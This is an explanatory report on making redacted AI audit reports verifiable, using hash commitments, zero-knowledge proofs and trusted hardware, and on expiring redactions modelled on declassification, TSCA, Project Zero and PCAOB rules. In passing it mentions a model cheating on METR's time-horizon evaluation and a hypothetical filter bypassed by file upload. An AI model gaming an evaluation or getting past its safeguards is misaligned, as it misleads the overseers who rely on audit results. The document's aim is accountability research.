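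Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted the ledger's 7,349 entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He found 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Anthropic may have opened more or fewer than 217 commitments, because fixing a flaw and opening its commitment are separate events.

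More than a quarter of the entries were therefore duplicates or withdrawn. Anthropic never deletes a hash, so readers can count these entries. But if Anthropic withdrew an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash and its date, and can't find out what was wrong with the entry.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed. Garrity (2026) noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the reveal dates did not match when the public first saw the findings. A hash proves only that a text existed by the day an outsider could first see the hash. Proving an earlier date requires a copy saved by another organisation or a timestamp from an independent service.

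The ledger also covers only what Anthropic chose to include. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in June the ledger omitted the one flaw Anthropic had publicly identified in its April announcement. By November, Anthropic's page included that flaw, which is in the FreeBSD operating system. The 7,349 entries were still only about a fifth of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic said its models had found, and readers cannot use the hashes to confirm the larger number.

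### Proving a statement about hidden data

Opening a commitment reveals the hidden text, but a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about the text without opening the commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the usual form, which has a public statement x, private evidence w called the witness, and a rule that decides whether w supports x. The prover convinces the verifier that a witness supporting x exists, and the verifier learns nothing else.

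In the filter report, the auditor could record each of the 400 attempts as a row with its route and result, and sign the root of a hash tree of the rows. The public statement would be that the rows under this root contain exactly 12 successes, all by the same route, and that every attempt by that route succeeded. The witness would be the rows and their salts, and the rule would be to rebuild the root from them, count the successes and compare the routes. Readers could then confirm the most important fact in the finding without learning that the route was file upload.

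Such a proof takes fairly little computation because it involves only a few hundred hashes and some counting. Proving that a hidden number lies in a range takes even less. Bulletproofs, a method from 2018, can do this with a proof smaller than a kilobyte. A developer could use it to prove that a number redacted to "fewer than 50" was below 50, provided that the auditor had committed to the number in a suitable form.

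These proofs concern what the auditor wrote down. Proving that a model really gave the recorded answers takes much more computation, because the proof has to cover the calculations inside the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts research from June 2017 to August 2025 into proofs about training, testing and inference (running a finished model). Testing is closest to an audit. For example, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes ezDPS, which lets a company prove that a model it has cryptographically committed to reaches a stated accuracy on a public dataset, without revealing the model.

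Another system, ZKAudit, lets a developer first prove that a model was trained on a committed dataset, then prove other facts about the hidden data and model, such as whether the data contained a copyrighted work. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), ZKAudit supports real models, including MobileNet v2, an image recognition model. The standard MobileNet v2 has about 3.5 million parameters, so a language model with 35 billion would be 10,000 times larger.

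Generating these proofs now takes far less computing time than it once did. One system for image models, vCNN, produced proofs up to 18,000 times faster than earlier methods. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 400 attempts in the filter report would take 100 hours, even if each attempt needed only one run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still calls such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic published a post on its progress towards provable inference for large language models.

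Trusted hardware is more practical today than zero-knowledge proofs. Some processors have a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. The chip hashes the software in that area and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, which lets outsiders check what ran there. In an attestable audit, the developer's model and the auditor's test both go into the sealed area, and only the score comes out. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* explains, outsiders can verify that a specific model took a specific test and that nobody modified the result, without trusting the auditor's computers or staff. The chip runs the model directly, so this takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. It also suits hazardous tests, since the auditor never has to show the developer the questions.

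But readers have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from sealed areas in recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer that hosts its own audit would have. An auditor could reduce this risk by running the test in a data centre that neither party controls.

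Even with perfect hardware, a flawed test can produce a misleading score. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended on how METR counted cheating. A sealed test would have certified whichever number its scoring code produced, and nobody would have seen the cheating unless the code also reported the model's behaviour. Similarly, a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model on the answers, then truthfully prove a high score that is weak evidence of the model's general ability. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examines such gaps between what these proofs assume and how developers may behave. It aims for a design in which a model can pass only if it has the property under audit, even when the developer is trying to cheat.

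### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed report can be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 flaw reports from Anthropic and said that 19 of the 34 he had analysed did not describe vulnerabilities. A valid hash for one of those 19 would have shown only that Anthropic had written the report and had not changed it since.

A hash tree can also be incomplete because, like a redaction log, it omits any finding that the developer talked the auditor out of beforehand. An auditor who saves the first draft could also sign it and publish the root of its hash tree before the developer reads it. When the final report came out, readers could see which passages differed from the draft if the auditor also published the draft's hashes and the salts of the unchanged passages.

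An auditor can also cheat by privately committing to several versions of a report, such as one favourable and one critical, and later opening whichever is more convenient. Anthropic's rule of never deleting a hash is a good defence, because readers can count the commitments it has never opened. For audits, a public register with one root per report would make a second version easy to notice.

Readers also cannot force anyone to open a commitment. In June, Garrity counted ten findings in Anthropic's ledger that were past the company's 90-day deadline and still sealed. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the deadline will fall to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, but it will still decide when to open each entry. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according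 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). An auditor could avoid depending on the developer's decision by leaving the text and salts with a regulator or external reviewer, with instructions on when to release them.

The hash of a dangerous protocol looks just like the hash of an embarrassing test score, so readers cannot judge from it whether a redaction was justified. They still have to rely on someone who has read the hidden text, but a commitment lets that person identify exactly which text they read. A reviewer could write, "I read the passage behind h6 and agree that it should stay secret for now." If the developer opened h6 three years later, readers could check that the passage was the one the reviewer had read and decide whether they agreed with the redaction.

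## Redactions that expire

A cryptographic commitment lets readers confirm that a passage released in 2030 is the one the auditor signed in 2027, but it doesn't require anyone to release the passage. A sunset clause adds that requirement by ending a redaction on a set date, or after a set event, unless someone renews it. US agencies with classified files, the EPA, a Google security research team and the board that inspects American accounting firms all have rules like this. The rules differ in how long information stays secret and who must act to extend that period.

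### How fast secrets age

The reason for hiding a security flaw mostly disappears once the developer has fixed it. When the flaw is in a service on the developer's own servers, one repair protects every customer, and a few weeks are enough to check that it holds. Software that people install themselves takes longer because each person has to update their copy. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't repair the copies on other people's computers, so a trick for getting past the model's safeguards could keep working for as long as anyone runs it.

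Training methods probably lose their value over a few generations of models, and new generations now come quickly. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and its argument about Opus 4.6 the following March. But a method's age matters less than whether the developer still uses it. A rival would gain little from a method that a developer used for one old model and then dropped. Developers carry good methods forward, though, and an old one that still shapes the newest model may be worth as much as ever.

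A protocol for growing a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way. It becomes less dangerous if a good vaccine arrives or the same details appear in a textbook, and more dangerous if cheaper equipment lets more people follow it. Nobody can say in advance when it will be safe to publish, or whether it ever will be. A single expiry date for the whole report would therefore keep the flaw redacted for too long and release the protocol too soon.

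### Old government files and old chemical claims

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". The official who first classifies the information can set an earlier date (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

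An agency head can exempt specific information from automatic declassification if its release would be expected to damage national security on one of nine grounds, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*. The agency must notify the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, who is also executive secretary of the classification appeals panel. Exemptions are temporary. In its summary of the order, the White House described the order as the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely, with enforceable deadlines even for exempted records.

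Automatic declassification has had mixed results. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) judged that, under the programme President Clinton started in 1995, agencies were declassifying "a fairly large percentage" of the records they reviewed. The approaching deadline seems to have worked partly by making agencies open vaults they had ignored for years. But the government could also postpone the deadline. David (2013) records that a 2003 order moved the automatic date for records from before 1982 to the end of 2006, and added four grounds for delay to the existing three. A developer that sets its own expiry dates could postpone them just as easily.

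Twenty-five years is far too long to withhold AI audit findings. A passage redacted in 2026 would become public at the end of 2051, when it would interest only historians.

The time limit in the chemical rule is closer to a useful length. When Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules in 2016, it set most claims to expire after ten years. The first claims reached that limit on 22 June 2026, and others follow on a rolling basis, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *TSCA CBI Re-Substantiation* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EPA publishes first round of expiring TSCA CBI claims* (2026) notes that a company can ask for up to ten more years, but it has to substantiate the claim again. If it misses the deadline or sends an incomplete request, it risks disclosure.

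Claims that Congress exempted from the duty to substantiate, such as those for manufacturing processes, also do not expire. An AI law copied from this one could therefore keep training methods secret permanently.

EPA warns companies before their confidentiality claims expire. On 24 April 2026, EPA (2026) published its first list of expiring claims, covering 22 June to 31 July, and promised to update it monthly. The list gives each claim's case number, expiry date and submission type but omits the company's name, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* (2026). Outsiders can therefore track the deadlines without knowing which companies made the claims.

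Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the first confidentiality claims have begun to expire. The law firm Steptoe reports that EPA expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. It is too early to calculate a meaningful release rate, which would show how often companies still think ten-year-old information is worth the paperwork to keep secret.

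### Deadlines for software vendors and audit firms

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It reports each flaw privately to the vendor, which has 90 days to fix it before the team publishes the details. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it.

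Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules several times. In 2015, after it had published flaws that Apple and Microsoft failed to fix within 90 days, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a fix, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2020, it began a trial of publishing flaws at 90 days whether or not the vendor had fixed them, unless both sides agreed otherwise, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

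Most recently, Willis (2025) announced that Google Project Zero would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. An entry in the team's *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, shows that it reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October and that the deadline is 28 January 2027. Readers can see that details are being withheld and when that should end, while attackers learn very little. Because the default is to publish, nearly every report should end in release, apart from any delays that both sides agree to.

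The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms that audit listed companies, uses release as a penalty. Its inspection reports have a public part on faulty audits and a second part on weaknesses in the firm's own quality control. By law the second part stays private at first. The firm then has 12 months to fix the weaknesses to the board's satisfaction, and the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) sets out what follows:

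1. The firm sends evidence of what it has changed.
2. Inspection staff evaluate the changes and make a recommendation.
3. The board decides whether the firm has dealt with each criticism.
4. A firm that loses has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision.
5. Unless the Commission overturns it, the board publishes the criticism.

According to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the board releases the original wording of a criticism and marks the report in its public list. Readers can therefore see what inspectors wrote at the time instead of a later summary. A firm can also satisfy the board before finishing a repair if the work could not have been done in 12 months and the firm shows a plan, milestones and real progress. Some criticisms may therefore stay private while the weakness persists.

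The PCAOB has the best figures of the four. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) covers decisions on 101 inspection reports. In about 66 per cent, the firm had dealt with every criticism, so the public will probably never learn what the inspectors had found. In the other 34 per cent, the firm had failed to deal with at least one criticism, which was therefore due for release.

The threat of release does not always lead to lasting fixes. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reported that the PCAOB had released criticisms of these two large firms for the fourth year in a row. The rules may also change, since PCAOB (2026) listed reporting and remediation among the subjects its advisers discussed that summer.

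| | Classified records | Chemical claims | Project Zero | Audit firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 25 years | 10 years | 90 days, plus 30 for users to update if the vendor fixes the flaw in time | 12 months without a satisfactory fix |
| Default if the secret's owner does nothing | Release | Loss of protection | Release | Release |
| Extension | Exemption on one of nine grounds | Up to 10 more years, with new evidence | By agreement, under the 2020 trial | Credit for a longer repair already under way |
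| Record | Agency notifies the oversight office | Public list of expiring claims | Public list of vendors, products and deadlines | Public list of firms that failed |
| How often it ends in release | "A fairly large percentage" of reviewed records (David's judgment) | Too early to tell | Nearly always, by design | 34% of cases decided in 2024 |

### Dates, events and reviews

A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge whether the redacted information still needs to be secret. But without that judgment, the date will often be too early or too late.

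An event trigger matches the reason for secrecy more closely. The end of Roger Stone's trial, for example, let the US Justice Department release passages it had withheld from the Mueller report. But someone has to confirm that the event happened. The evaluators of OpenAI's monitoring system had only the company's statement that it had patched the flaws they found. The PCAOB has the same problem. Its *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a 2026 staff paper that the board has not approved, looked at 34 firms. The failed efforts included a bare assertion that "all staff exercise due professional care" and a training course that two of seven partners attended. An AI developer's statement that it has fixed a flaw should not start or stop the countdown to disclosure until the auditor has tested the fix.

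Project Zero and the PCAOB also treat repairs in opposite ways. Project Zero publishes the details of a software flaw after the vendor fixes it, because they can then come out safely. When an audit firm fixes its quality control, the PCAOB keeps its criticism private to reward the repair, so investors who relied on the firm's earlier audits never learn how weak its controls were. Readers of an AI audit report are in a similar position, and they also need to know about the developer's past failures to judge how far to trust its next report. The PCAOB's rule would suit an unpublished criticism of a developer's internal procedures better than a passage cut from a public report.

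Periodic review can take account of vaccines, new publications and changes in a developer's methods, but it needs enough reviewers. Without them, cases pile up, as they have at the classification appeals panel. If a redaction stays in place when its review is missed, it could become permanent because no one ever reviews it.

### Release unless renewed, or secret unless challenged

Suppose a three-year-old report has 20 redactions, four of which are still justified. The other 16 cover information that no longer needs to be secret, and revealing three of those would embarrass the developer.

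If passages stay secret until someone challenges them, outsiders have to choose which ones to challenge without seeing the text. Suppose 16 of a report's 20 redactions are no longer needed, and outsiders have time to contest five. If they pick at random, on average four of the five will be redactions that are no longer needed. Even if they win all four of those challenges, the other 12 will remain.

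Suppose a report has 20 redacted passages. Four still contain secrets, and the other 16 no longer need to be hidden, though three of them would embarrass the developer. If redactions expire unless the developer asks to renew them, the developer will ask to keep the four secrets and the three embarrassing passages hidden, and the other 13 will be published automatically. A reviewer then has to read seven requests instead of 20. Even if the reviewer approves them all, only three passages will stay hidden unnecessarily.

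The default puts the work on the party that knows what the passage contains. It also makes a renewal request informative. In this example, 43 per cent of renewal requests hide something stale and embarrassing, compared with 15 per cent of the original redactions. Readers should look harder at a redaction that a developer has asked to renew, especially if no independent party tested the reasons.

Release by default is also risky, because a clerk can give away a real secret by missing a deadline. EPA's advance notices are a sensible precaution. But if a passage could help someone kill people, notice isn't enough, and the passage should stay redacted unless someone decides to release it.

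### A release schedule for AI audit reports

California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep the unredacted text for years but set no date for releasing it. Once the retention period ends, a developer may delete the original, which would make the redaction permanent even if no one had decided that it should be.

Existing practice at AI companies only partly provides for redactions that expire. Anthropic reveals entries in its ledger of software flaws, but it decides when. Sato later listed the cuts from METR's GPT-5 report without restoring the text. One of OpenAI's sample contract terms limits secrecy to two years but does not require anyone to publish.

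A law or an audit contract could go further with a schedule like this one. The proposed terms are based on how quickly each kind of secret seems to lose its sensitivity.

| Withheld finding | Released when | Maximum term before renewal | Test for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw or gap in a safeguard | 30 days after the auditor confirms the fix | 6 months | The auditor confirms that the flaw is still open, and the developer gives a date for the fix |
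| Business figure, such as customer numbers or compute | Anyone publishes a figure about as exact | 1 year | The developer explains what a competitor could do with the figure now, and why a range would not be enough |
| Training method | The developer stops using it, or anyone describes it in public | 2 years | The developer still uses the method, and rivals could not learn it from publications or the released model |
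| Biological or chemical detail | Outside specialists agree that it is safe to publish | 2 years between reviews | The specialists find that it could still help someone cause serious harm |

In the first three rows, a redacted passage becomes public unless the developer renews the redaction. In the last row, the passage stays secret, but the auditor says publicly if the review is late.

Suppose the auditor published the invented filter report, with its three redactions, on 1 December 2026. The name of the leaky feature (R1) would become public 30 days after the auditor had tested the fix. If the gap were still open on 1 June 2027, the developer would have to ask for more time, and the auditor would announce that a flaw found six months earlier remained unfixed. This is gentler than Project Zero's rule, which lets the team publish the details of an unfixed flaw. The reason is that people can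 stop using a faulty program, but the possible victims of a pathogen can't protect themselves by reading about a filter. The number of customers (R2) would become public on 1 December 2027, unless the developer could show that the figure, 30, still mattered to a competitor.

The redaction of how often staff check those customers' accounts (R3) would have the same six-month term as R1. But fixing the filter would not make the checking routine public, so the developer might ask to keep the redaction. The auditor could then compare the request with the routine in use. If staff had since moved from daily checks to continuous monitoring, publishing the old sentence would give an intruder no current information, and readers could see how strong the control was when the auditor relied on it.

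The expiry schedule has to fit the retention rules. If a training method is redacted for two years and renewed once, the redaction ends within the five years that California requires the unredacted text to be kept. A second renewal would outlast that period, so every renewal should extend the duty to keep the text and any salts needed to open a commitment.

Expiry would also give readers a record of what a developer's past redactions hid, which they now lack. If a developer chooses which passages to restore, it will restore the harmless ones first. Under a schedule, it can keep hidden only the passages it is willing to defend. Suppose 40 redactions reach their expiry dates, 32 lapse, and four of those turn out to have hidden something damaging to the report's conclusion. The other eight stay hidden, so between four and 12 of the 40 were damaging, or 10 to 30 per cent. That range is wide,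 but it is based on evidence, and readers could use it to judge the same developer's later redactions.

### Vaguer reports and lasting hazards

One objection to expiring redactions is that people will write less frankly if they know the full text will become public. The European Commission made a similar argument about platforms' risk reports. The objection has some force when a developer writes a report voluntarily, because the developer can leave awkward details out of the draft, and lifting the redactions later would not reveal them.

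The objection is weaker when the company under review doesn't write the report. PCAOB inspectors write their criticisms knowing that some will become public, and the firm cannot delete them. In the Illinois audits, the auditor will also write the report, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has more reason to be gentle than a PCAOB inspector. For voluntary reports, a longer first term may be worth accepting in exchange for frankness, since a developer worried about what a rival will do next quarter has less to fear from publication in three years.

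The other objection is that a hazard may outlast any expiry date, and a mistaken release cannot be reversed. Keeping hazardous details secret by default answers most of this, but gives developers a reason to call a commercial secret a hazard. Anthropic has already cited both hazard and commercial secrecy in defending its cuts to METR's November assessment. The auditor should therefore decide which row a passage belongs in. If the developer gives both reasons, the commercial term should apply unless outside specialists confirm the hazard.

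Those specialists should also read expiring passages together, because old details that are each harmless could reveal a current secret if released at once.
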